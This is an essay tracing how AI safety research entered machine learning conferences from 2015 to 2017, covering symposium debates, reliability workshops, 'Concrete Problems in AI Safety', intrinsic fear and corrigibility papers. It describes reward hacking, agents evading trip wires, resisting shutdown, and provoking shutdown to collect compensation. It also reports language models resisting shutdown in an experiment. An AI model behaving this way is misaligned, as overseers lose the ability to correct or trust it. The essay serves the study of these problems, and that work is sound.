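Without the breaks, this comes to four and a half hours, with an hour and a half for near-term issues and three for human-level AI and its consequences. Yet the announcement does not mention human-level or general AI, meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. It does mention military robotics, but that was only a possible topic for the near-term panel. Conn, Krakovna and Hyland all wrote accounts of the day, and none reports any discussion of military robots or privacy.

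The panel titles were on the programme and "future consequences" could include general AI, so the organisers did not conceal the long-term content. They may have thought that employment and liability would attract researchers who would have avoided an event on superintelligence. The committee's choice of this proposal is weak evidence that NIPS considered general AI a suitable theme and better evidence that it wanted to discuss social impact.

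Most of what is known about the arguments comes from those three accounts. Krakovna's and Conn's are less independent than Hyland's, because both were connected with a sponsor that wanted more safety research. Hyland had no part in the organising, but her notes leave out the evening session, including the talks by Bostrom and Liang and the panel on research priorities.

### Jobs, liability and unknown objectives

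Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, argued that the machines of the industrial revolution had replaced physical power, while computers now supply mental power and might replace workers instead of complementing them. Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, asked who is to blame if a self-driving car hits a wall to save a child. A manufacturer is usually responsible for a defect, but this car did what its makers programmed it to do. One possible answer is that the passenger accepted the risk by getting in. Kerr also asked whether to trust a diagnostic program or a doctor when they disagree, which is harder to answer if the program has the better record.

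While discussing cars and medicine, the near-term panel then came close to a central problem of long-term safety, without assuming a superintelligent machine. One speaker (Hyland was fairly confident it was Lawrence) said that some ethical questions have no right answer because nobody knows the objective function, the quantity a system should maximise. Trying to encode a single system of values might therefore be futile. Another panellist replied that robust loss functions exist for this situation. A loss function measures a system's errors, and a robust one is meant to give acceptable results even if the objective is somewhat wrong. Taylor's quantilizers, which she presented in Phoenix two months later, were meant to address the same problem.

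The speakers agreed most widely about employment. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reports that nearly all of them expected AI to harm the job market. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, called unemployment "the biggest challenge". LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, pointed out that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine. Brynjolfsson and Ng thought the comparison failed because technology was now changing much faster. Bostrom said that thinking machines would be more like the rise of the human species than like the steam engine, but he was more cheerful about unemployment, since aristocrats, children and retired people had managed to enjoy life without jobs.

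The remarks in Conn's account must come from more than one discussion, although they read like a single conversation. According to the timetable, Brynjolfsson was only on the near-term panel, which did not include LeCun or Bostrom. According to a note in the shorter version, HuffPost's *The AI Wars* (2015), Conn grouped the highlights by topic, and the discussions did not necessarily occur in that order. The reported positions are probably accurate, but some of the apparent replies may have been separate remarks made hours apart.

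### Could anyone forecast general AI?

Ng was the best-known sceptic on the human-level panel. According to Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, his main argument was that even superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting contests, cannot predict anything five years ahead, so predictions over longer periods are useless. Hyland's notes support the general point, recording Ng as saying that seeing into the future is hard if not impossible.

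Shanahan, the moderator, replied that complete uncertainty beyond five years also means that nobody can rule out general AI in 20 years. He was right, and Ng's claim of uncertainty is in tension with his comparison of general AI to settling another star system, which is itself a confident long-range forecast. But Shanahan's point establishes only that general AI within 20 years was possible, not how likely it was, so it cannot settle how much effort safety research deserved in 2015. Ng could also have argued that researchers who know nothing about future systems cannot tell which safety work will apply to them, and Shanahan's reply would not have answered that.

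The accounts of Ng's remarks differ. Krakovna wrote that he had updated his well-known remark about worrying over "overpopulation on Mars" by moving the overpopulation to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. Hyland recorded two separate remarks. She quoted Ng as saying that "working on AGI [artificial general intelligence] today is like working on colonising Alpha Centauri", and paraphrased him as saying that forming a committee about evil robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hyland's version seems more reliable, because she took notes during the panel and Krakovna's looks like a blend of the two remarks. In Hyland's version, the Alpha Centauri remark was about the futility of trying to build general AI at that time, and only the Mars remark was about the futility of worrying.

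Krakovna reported that Ng endorsed long-term safety research, saying it was not his cup of tea but that someone should do it. He evidently tolerated the work, but "endorsed" is probably too strong. Conn drew much the same conclusion as Krakovna, but she quotes Ng as being "glad there are other parts of society studying ethical parts of AI". Ethics is a much broader subject than long-term safety, and "other parts of society" suggests that he did not see it as a job for machine learning researchers. Hyland noted only that Ng did not object to other people working on general AI.

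LeCun doubted that the route to general AI was known, and compared progress to travelling through mountains in fog, where some peaks are visible and an unknown number are hidden behind them. One visible peak was presumably unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data that people have not labelled, since both he and Ng stressed its importance. The analogy is a good argument against estimating when general AI will arrive by listing the remaining problems and adding up the years each will take. But like Ng's argument, it doesn't rule out that few peaks are hidden. LeCun and Ng both thought another "AI winter" was likely, in which research would stall for years or decades, but none had come by late 2026.

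LeCun also doubted that advanced AI would be dangerous in the way people imagined. He said that human brains are far from general and that evolution has given them basic survival instincts. Machines, he said, would lack the drives that make people harm each other, and he saw no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation. Conn's and Hyland's accounts of these remarks agree closely. His remarks are a reasonable answer to films about resentful robots, but they don't address Omohundro's argument that a machine would have reason to protect itself even without such an instinct, because self-protection helps with almost any goal. None of the three accounts records anyone in Montréal making this reply to LeCun.

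Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued that society had to prepare for "better AI" as well as for general AI, because security and risk problems had already appeared. According to Conn, the panellists all agreed that progress would be gradual and that general AI would not arrive as a single event. According to Hyland's notes, one speaker mildly disagreed, and thought people might later see the turning point as the moment when computers could read open-ended texts on any subject.

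### Legg's research problems

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". He meant that the risks were not as close as the media implied, but that the technical problems deserved more thought and money. He argued that if society was approaching such a large transition, it was better to prepare early than to start looking for answers once it needed them.

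On the research-priorities panel he named four subjects, which Krakovna listed without explaining them:

- Goal-system stability is the question of whether a system keeps its original goals as it learns or changes itself.
- Interruptibility means that operators can stop a system and that the system does not learn to prevent this. It is close to the corrigibility that Soares and his co-authors had written about for the Austin workshop.
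- Sandboxing, or containment, means running a system in an environment from which it cannot affect the outside world.
- Formalisation means turning thought experiments, such as those in *Superintelligence*, into precise problems.

The list is important partly because Legg, who presented it, helped to run one of the leading AI laboratories, so nobody could dismiss him as an outsider. He also described work that could lead to definitions, theorems and experiments, which main-track reviewers required. Ng's objection about forecasts applies less to this work, since researchers can study whether a learning agent resists interruption without knowing when general AI will arrive. Of the three, only Krakovna gives the list, but it fits Conn's direct quotations from Legg.

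Just before this panel, Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, had given a talk on "the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI", meaning the difficulty of stating exactly what a system should do. The same problem was behind the earlier exchange about unknown objectives.

### LeCun, Liang and Dwork on interpretability

The sharpest technical disagreement Krakovna reported was over whether making a system interpretable makes it less effective. It most likely took place on the research-priorities panel, the only one that included LeCun, Liang and Dwork together. Interpretability was Krakovna's research topic at the time, which may explain why she gave the exchange a full paragraph while Conn did not cover it.

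LeCun thought the main benefit of interpretability was robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when conditions change. He expected that better transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another, would provide robustness anyway, without reducing performance. Liang answered that developers have to explain to the rest of the world what their systems are doing, and that this was becoming more important in many applications. LeCun also questioned whether supposedly transparent methods are transparent. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, but a person may be unable to follow a tree with thousands of branches. Dwork, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, said the field needed a clearer definition of interpretability before it could draw any conclusions.

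Even a perfectly robust system would not resolve Liang's concern, because a patient or a court may be entitled to an explanation of a correct decision. LeCun's claim about robustness is also open to doubt. At a NIPS workshop the next day, Rich Caruana described a medical model which had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma tend to do better than others. The pattern was real, probably because these patients went to hospital sooner and doctors watched them more closely. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have put them in danger. The model could score well on test data and still contain this error, and people found it only because they could read the model's rules.

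Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, had said earlier that day that people could still control what they got out of a machine, because they could reprogram it if they disliked or did not understand the results. But as Caruana's example shows, someone first has to notice that the results are wrong. Dwork's request for a definition remained open, and interpretability researchers returned to it at workshops over the next two years.

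### After Montréal

Conn concluded that the speakers disagreed more about when to start safety research than about whether to do it. That is a fair description of what they said, but the difference is small in practice, because someone who thinks general AI is as remote as a colony at Alpha Centauri has little reason to fund or conduct such research now. The organisers also chose the speakers, so we can't infer from their views what the thousands of other researchers at NIPS thought.

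The discussion continued among people who disagreed. LeCun had proposed a meeting on the future of AI, which took place in New York in January 2016. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2016) published highlights from a symposium at New York University that month. On 11 December 2015, the day after the Montréal symposium, OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit laboratory that intended to keep AI beneficial. NIPS kept the symposium format for 2016 and again included a social theme, the narrower topic of machine learning and the law.

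## How did workshops on reliable machine learning take in long-term safety?

Workshops on reliable machine learning treated long-term safety as part of the engineering problem of building systems that keep working when conditions change. Like the problems Legg had listed in Montréal, this one did not depend on forecasts of general AI. Three workshops called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild were held, at ICML 2016, NIPS 2016 and ICML 2017. Nearly all the talks at the NIPS 2016 workshop concerned existing systems. In December 2017 some of the same organisers held a NIPS workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence, where most of the talks were about making systems do what people want.

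### Four workshops and their topics

Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, helped organise all four workshops. He organised the first with Dietterich and Liang, who had spoken at the Montréal symposium, and Weller, who had co-organised the symposium. The other two organisers, Taylor and Andrew Critch, were from MIRI.

| Workshop | Organisers | Topics on which they invited papers |
|---|---|---|
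| ICML, New York, 23 June 2016 | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Critch, Taylor, Weller | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| NIPS, Barcelona, 9 December 2016 | Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Weller, David Duvenaud, Liang | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring |
| ICML, Sydney, 11 August 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller, Smitha Milli | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring, value alignment, reward hacking, human factors |
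| NIPS, Long Beach, 9 December 2017 (Aligned Artificial Intelligence) | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, David Krueger, Anca Dragan | Learning complex rewards, engineering reliable systems, handling bounded rationality and incomplete information |

Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), the call for papers for the first workshop, names robustness, adaptation and monitoring as its three topics. Robustness includes handling both unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to fool a system. A self-driving car, for example, should still recognise a stop sign with stickers on it. Adaptation means that a system notices changes in its surroundings and adjusts, as a surgical assistant would have to in a hospital with different instruments. Monitoring means that people can tell whether a large system is still working well and can step in if it is not. A bank's staff cannot check a million loan decisions one by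 one, so they need another way to notice when the decisions get worse.

Almost any machine learning researcher could have written this list. The only explicit reference to the long term is the stated aim of making AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run". The words "robust and beneficial" also appear in the title of the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015.

Steinhardt's call for papers for the NIPS 2016 workshop, which he posted in September, does not contain the phrase, and the two MIRI researchers were no longer among the organisers. But the technical content had moved closer to long-term safety. The organisers now asked how to deploy autonomous systems safely "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible", and they added two topics.

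One was awareness, a system's ability to recognise when its own predictions are unreliable. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings should report that it cannot transcribe a noisy one reliably, instead of producing a confident but wrong transcript. In April, the organisers had included part of this under robustness, asking how to identify bad inputs and respond cautiously.

The other was value learning, in which a system works out what people want from it. A household system told to save electricity would need to learn that the residents still want the freezer on. In April the organisers had given this half a sentence, under adaptation, about how an agent should act in a new situation when it is uncertain about its loss function. By September they were asking how to learn a function that balances "all relevant considerations", how to act while unsure of it, and how to make a system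 reflect its users' values. Their question about intervention became vaguer, changing from how to give people tools to "meaningfully intervene" to which tools could help if things went wrong.

NeurIPS's official abstract for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists the other four topics but omits value learning. The next year, the organisers invited papers on value alignment and on reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. Neither topic appears in ICML's abstract for the workshop of the same name, which lists only robustness, awareness and adaptation, with human factors as their context. The organisers may have thought that more familiar topics would appeal to a general audience, or they may have written the abstracts earlier or cut them to fit. Anyone who judged these workshops by the conferences' descriptions would underestimate how much long-term safety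 the organisers wanted.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016, between that year's two calls, Steinhardt and five co-authors released a preprint, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), that gave the subject much of its vocabulary. Three of the six worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and the others at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. The paper dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It described five problems, using an office-cleaning robot as the example.

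The problem of negative side effects arises when a designer rewards one result and ignores everything else. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path if that is quicker. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases but cannot list everything else the robot might damage. A general penalty for changing the environment is hard to define. If the penalty covers every difference from the starting state, the robot will try to stop other people from changing things. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing may be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

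Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent's influence. One measure of influence, called empowerment, is how much information the agent's actions can transmit to its surroundings. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses adds only one bit by this measure, because the agent can either press it or not. The penalty could also encourage a robot to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

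Reward hacking is the second problem. The robot can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up. If a designer notices that a robot which cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and rewards it for using bleach, the robot might pour bleach down the drain. Something similar had already happened when researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a timekeeping circuit. The algorithm produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

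Amodei and colleagues argued that these mistakes have common causes, and so are a research subject rather than separate errors by careless designers. The robot, for example, can judge the state of the office only through its own imperfect sensors, and many other systems have the same limitation. This is a good reason to study the cases together, but it does not imply a common solution, and the paper's remedies are partial. A cap on the total reward would prevent some extreme strategies, but the robot could still close its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

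Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when careful evaluation is too expensive to do often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it cannot ask the staff about every object. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments in which an agent sees its reward on only a tenth of its attempts, to test whether it can learn almost as fast as one that always sees it.

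Safe exploration concerns the risks of trial and error. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers who train robot helicopters can program an emergency manoeuvre that takes over near the ground. Such safeguards work when engineers know all the dangers in advance, which becomes less likely as tasks become more complex.

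The last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. A robot that learned its trade on a factory floor might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash someone's pet. One standard method gives each training example x the weight

w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x)

where p₀ is the distribution of inputs in training and p* the distribution in use. Suppose that 10 per cent of a speech system's training recordings are noisy, but half of the recordings in use will be. Each noisy recording then counts 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times, and each clear one 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56 times. If only one training recording in 1,000 is noisy, its weight is 500, and the result depends on very few examples. If none is noisy, the method cannot help at all. Steinhardt's ICML call had asked about exactly this case, in which the two distributions have no overlap.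 The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input never changes, and developers cannot check this assumption without correct answers from the new setting.

Amodei and colleagues did not base their case on superintelligence, because they thought such extreme scenarios could lead to speculation "that lack[s] precision" and were not needed to discuss accidents productively. They wrote that MIRI had worked on some of the same issues, but more philosophically and without much focus on modern machine learning. But they expected their own approach to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

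The concern with much more capable systems still appears in places. One proposed defence against reward hacking is a trip wire, a weakness that designers plant so they can stop any agent that exploits it. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, leave it alone and do subtler harm elsewhere. A solution that works on the cleaning robot might therefore fail on a more intelligent system, and experiments on simple agents might not reveal this.

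The vocabulary of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" soon appeared in the workshops. The paper called for models that can detect when they are performing badly, an ability the NIPS call named "awareness" three months later. The 2017 ICML call included reward hacking as a topic. This is weak evidence that the ideas had spread, because the same people were involved in the paper and the workshops. Steinhardt co-wrote the paper and organised the workshops, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Hadfield-Menell, Taylor and Krueger.

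Long-term safety also received some attention outside these workshops. At a separate NIPS 2016 workshop on deep reinforcement learning, Chelsea Finn and colleagues presented an algorithm for learning from limited feedback. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, described it as work on scalable oversight. Finn is among those thanked in the acknowledgements of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Mallah (2017) drew heavily on that paper and on MIRI's research agendas for a survey of safety research published by the Future of Life Institute.

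### The day in Barcelona

The second reliability workshop was one of 28 NIPS workshops on 9 December 2016. Its schedule lists twelve talks totaling four and three-quarter hours (NIPS, 2016).

Several talks were about running machine learning in a business. Martin Zinkevich opened with "Rules for Reliable Machine Learning". D. Sculley presented a rubric for scoring how well a company has tested a system already in use, and in the afternoon described a debugger for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Jennifer Hill drew lessons about causal inference from a data analysis competition.

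Other talks dealt with deliberate attacks. Doug Tygar, a computer security researcher, spoke after lunch. Ian Goodfellow followed with a talk on adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs of the kind that Fuxin Li had described in Phoenix. Octavian Suciu's talk, "Summoning Demons", covered bugs in machine learning software that an attacker could exploit.

Yishay Mansour took a more theoretical approach and described corrupted data as a game. An adversary chooses one rule from a fixed list of ways to alter the data, and a predictor tries to get the right answer anyway. Mansour and his co-authors showed that a predictor learning from clean examples does nearly as well as possible by choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the corrupted versions. A spam filter could prepare this way for ten known tricks, but the result does not cover an eleventh. It therefore does not cover the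 hardest cases in long-term safety, which are those nobody has anticipated.

Mykel Kochenderfer explained how engineers built and validated a new collision avoidance system for aircraft. Amodei and colleagues had praised the formal verification of such a system, which means proving mathematically that it behaves as intended. They also noted that this is often not feasible for modern machine learning, so the workshop could look to aviation for a high standard of safety but researchers could not simply apply its methods to neural networks.

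Judging by the titles, only one talk was about what a system should aim for. Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, spoke on "Learning Reliable Objectives" for half an hour, about a tenth of the total speaking time. The day ended with a discussion of why it is hard to keep machine learning reliable in practice.

CSER, the Cambridge centre that co-sponsored the workshop, counts "29 cutting-edge papers in AI safety" there. Krakovna, in her highlights of the conference, named only three papers from the workshop as relevant to long-term safety:

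- Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it.
- Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell asked "Should Robots Have Off Switches?"
- Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed a method for avoiding repeated catastrophes, called intrinsic fear.

Krakovna called her list "some papers", so it may be incomplete, but she was looking for this kind of work and had no obvious reason to leave much of it out. Probably more than three papers, but far fewer than 29, had a long-term motive. CSER's figure is reasonable only if "AI safety" includes reliability in general, such as debugging and protection against hackers. Krakovna also used the term broadly, describing that year's symposium on machine learning and the law as covering "near-term AI safety". A reader who knows CSER as a centre for research on existential risk could easily read the figure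 more narrowly.

CSER also credits the workshops with providing a place to publish, but they did so only in the limited sense that any workshop does.

### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) shows how a safety concern could become an ordinary machine learning paper. Lipton was at the University of California, San Diego, and his four co-authors were at Microsoft Research. They wanted to know whether an agent that has experienced a catastrophe many times will learn to stop causing it.

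They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), a well-known type of reinforcement learning agent that had learned to play Atari video games. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each move, training shifts the estimate towards a target. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, this is

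target = r + max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience contains almost no examples of one. This is a form of distributional shift that the agent causes by improving. Training continues on the safer data, and because every update to the network can affect its estimates for other states, the estimates for dangerous states gradually become wrong. The agent then returns to those states and repeats the mistake. Lipton and colleagues named this cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push the same boulder uphill forever. An agent that stores a separate estimate for each state in a table does not have this problem, but tables are impractical for large tasks.

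Their remedy adds a second network, the danger model, which estimates the probability d(s) that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program puts the last few states before it on a list of dangerous states and the earlier ones on a list of safe states. The number of states counted as dangerous is the fear radius. The danger model trains on equal numbers from both lists, so old catastrophes remain in its training data however rare they become. The agent's target changes to

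target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × d(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. The agent can therefore learn to turn back near a catastrophe without having to go through it again.

The first test was a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 to the left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward each turn equals the position, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the game ends. The simple solution is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. The DQN quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but then alternated between this strategy and always going right. It kept falling off at a constant rate, however long it trained.

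Lipton and colleagues gave the fearful version a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40. The penalty for a state with an estimated danger of 50 per cent is therefore 40 × 0.5 = 20, more than the player could earn in 20 turns at the top. Even at 5 per cent, the penalty is 2, about twice the highest reward for a turn. These penalties are large enough to outweigh the reward near the edge, and the fearful agent had far fewer catastrophes.

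The second test was Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. An ordinary DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. With a short fear radius, some fearful agents failed only a few hundred times over millions of moves, but others did badly. In the bad runs, the danger model signalled danger only five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it. A radius of 20 gave more warning, but early in training every attempt lasted fewer than 20 moves, so the program labelled every state dangerous. The researchers solved this by increasing the penalty gradually over the first million moves.

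In both tests, agents with intrinsic fear did far better than otherwise identical agents without it. Training the DQN more often on its past failures, a simpler alternative, brought no improvement. This suggests that the warning zone around a catastrophe matters as well as the memory of it.

The method needs a person or program to recognise each catastrophe when it happens, and the agent must go through a number of them before it learns. Hundreds of failures do no harm when the failure is a fallen pole, but they would if it were a car crash. The designer also has to choose a suitable radius and penalty, and the Cart-Pole results depend heavily on that choice.

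Lipton and colleagues also assumed that a sensible agent never needs to be close to a catastrophe, but one of their own examples casts doubt on this. They imagined a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave, so it is drawn towards cutting the customer. Any barber works a moment away from a cut, so penalizing every state that close to one might teach the robot not to shave at all.

In a later version of the paper, the researchers tested the method on three Atari games. The fearful agents earned more reward in all three, but in Seaquest they had about as many catastrophes as before. The researchers suggested that the agent may have accepted catastrophes for a higher score. If so, the penalty was just another term in the sum the agent maximised and could not guarantee safety. Later research on the idea includes *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025).

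The 2016 paper uses cars and household robots as its examples, and nothing in it depends on superintelligence. Krakovna still included it among the three workshop papers she chose for their relevance to long-term safety. Whether work of this kind counted as near-term or long-term safety depended mostly on why readers cared about the result.

### Alignment in the title

The third reliability workshop, in Sydney, was the first without a senior researcher such as Dietterich or Liang among its organisers. They included Milli and three organisers from the previous year (ICML, 2017). The workshop with "aligned" in its title took place four months later in Long Beach.

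In *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues included value alignment in the official workshop description, which earlier abstracts had not done. They compared AI systems to employees and other human agents, whose incentives often differ from those of the people they work for. They set out three challenges. The first was to learn rewards that reflect human preferences, for instance by asking people to judge an agent's behaviour when they cannot write a formula for it. The second was to engineer reliable systems, which included most of the subject matter of the earlier workshops. The third was to cope with the limits of machines and of users, who give incomplete instructions and make mistakes, so that a robot that sees someone burn toast, for example, does not conclude that the person likes it burnt.

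The programme had changed as much as the description. Of the ten talks, at least six were about learning, specifying or supervising what people want, compared with one of twelve in Barcelona. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", spoke on learning from human feedback, and Leike on learning reward functions. Satinder Singh discussed when an agent should ask people which side effects they mind. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compared alignment to incomplete contracts, which cannot cover every situation, so the parties have to fill the gaps in some other way. Hadrien Hendrikx presented work on safely interrupting groups of learning agents.

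In 2017, Goodfellow spoke again about adversarial robustness, this time under the heading of "aligned AI", but the schedule had no talks on production engineering or software bugs. The closing discussion was about open problems in AI alignment, whereas in 2016 it had been about reliability in practice.

Safety researchers had gained a full day at a leading conference for problems that had mostly been on posters a year earlier. They probably lost some contact with the engineers and security specialists who had filled the programme in Barcelona and had less reason to attend a workshop on alignment. The separation seems to have lasted. Krakovna, who helped to run a workshop on safe machine learning at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations, wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) that one of its main goals was to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers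 together.

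## How did switching off an AI become a peer-reviewed problem?

While the reliability workshops were under way, papers on one problem in long-term AI safety passed main-track review at two conferences. The problem was how to build an AI system that lets people switch it off. MIRI announced a paper on it in October 2014, and one of the authors presented it at the AAAI ethics workshop in Austin the following January. UAI accepted a paper on the subject in 2016, and IJCAI accepted two more in 2017. Each accepted paper addressed a narrower question than the workshop paper had.

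### Why would a machine resist correction?

When programmers find a bug in an ordinary program, they stop it and change the code. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argued that a much more capable system might be able to prevent this, and would usually have a reason to. The paper considered an agent that maximizes the expected value of a utility function U. If its programmers switch it off or replace U with a better function, it will stop working towards U, and it judges either change only by U. Even if the agent understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it still has a reason to resist, because that knowledge does not change what U rewards.

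The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this argument supports fears of catastrophe. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that an agent can have many goals, and that staying switched on may help with one and harm another. A dog may want to eat what it finds in the street and still drop it when its owner asks. An argument that an AI would resist shutdown even when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe has to assume that the AI gives little weight to human welfare. Thorstad is right that the assumption is needed, but Soares and colleagues were worried about utility functions that programmers had got wrong, and such a function might well leave out human welfare.

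Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore probably explain much of the result, and nothing harmful was at stake in the task.

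Soares and colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. They set four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

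Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious solutions. One was to add penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. An agent with a reason to deceive would look for ways to mislead people that the programmers' definition of deception did not cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The other was to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. They imagined a system meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turned out to be. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and would still resist when people tried to stop it from drugging them. Two years later, researchers at Berkeley based their solution on uncertainty of this kind.

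### Paying an agent not to care

Soares and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically in three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. One utility function, U_N, is the programmers' imperfect attempt to describe the agent's normal task. Another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The researchers wanted to combine them so that the agent would meet five conditions: shut down after a press, do nothing to prevent a press, do nothing to cause one, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue U_N.

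The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and the programmers will press the button half the time. The agent expects 5 if it leaves the button alone. If it can give up 1 unit of value to reduce the chance of a press to 10 per cent, it expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it interferes. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. It expects 15 if it leaves the button alone and 20 if it gives up 1 unit to make sure of a press. An agent that could not reach the button might do harm on purpose so that people would press it.

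The remedy was a technique called utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the guard or the explosives, and Armstrong's idea was to make it indifferent to the explosion. In the 2015 version, the agent receives compensation for a press:

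U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

The first part of f adds the value the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. In the first example, f is 10 − 0 = 10, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, but only 9 if it interferes. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down after a press and will not give up any value under U_N to change the chance of a press.

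They also showed two ways the construction fails. In the first, the agent is writing software for heavy construction machines, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra work. The compensation makes up for anything the agent loses under U_S, however large, so the agent will not do even the smallest amount of extra work. As a result, the machines it has programmed do not obey the button, even though the agent itself does.

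The second failure involves a coin toss. The agent gets 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches the coin. Suppose it can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent receives that amount as compensation after tails. With the arm, it gets 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds one. A more powerful agent might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointing result, so that people would shut it down and it would collect the compensation.

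Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expectations differently might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the problem with the machines, because the compensation that caused it was central to the method. They also had no good definition of shutting down, since an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it simply stopped. They concluded that the problem was still "wide open" and suspected that no simple combination of the two functions would work.

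*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later supported the suspicion by proving that no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a broad class of problems in which the agent observes only part of its situation. The paper proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the rewards for safety.

### Interruption as a learning problem

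*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote "Corrigibility", was the first of these papers to pass main-track review. MIRI called it "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had written a correct reward function, and asked whether people who interrupt a reinforcement learning agent during training might teach it to avoid interruptions.

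Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns the robot nothing. Counting only these rewards, work outside earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The designers wanted it to work outside, but it has learned about their interventions instead of its task.

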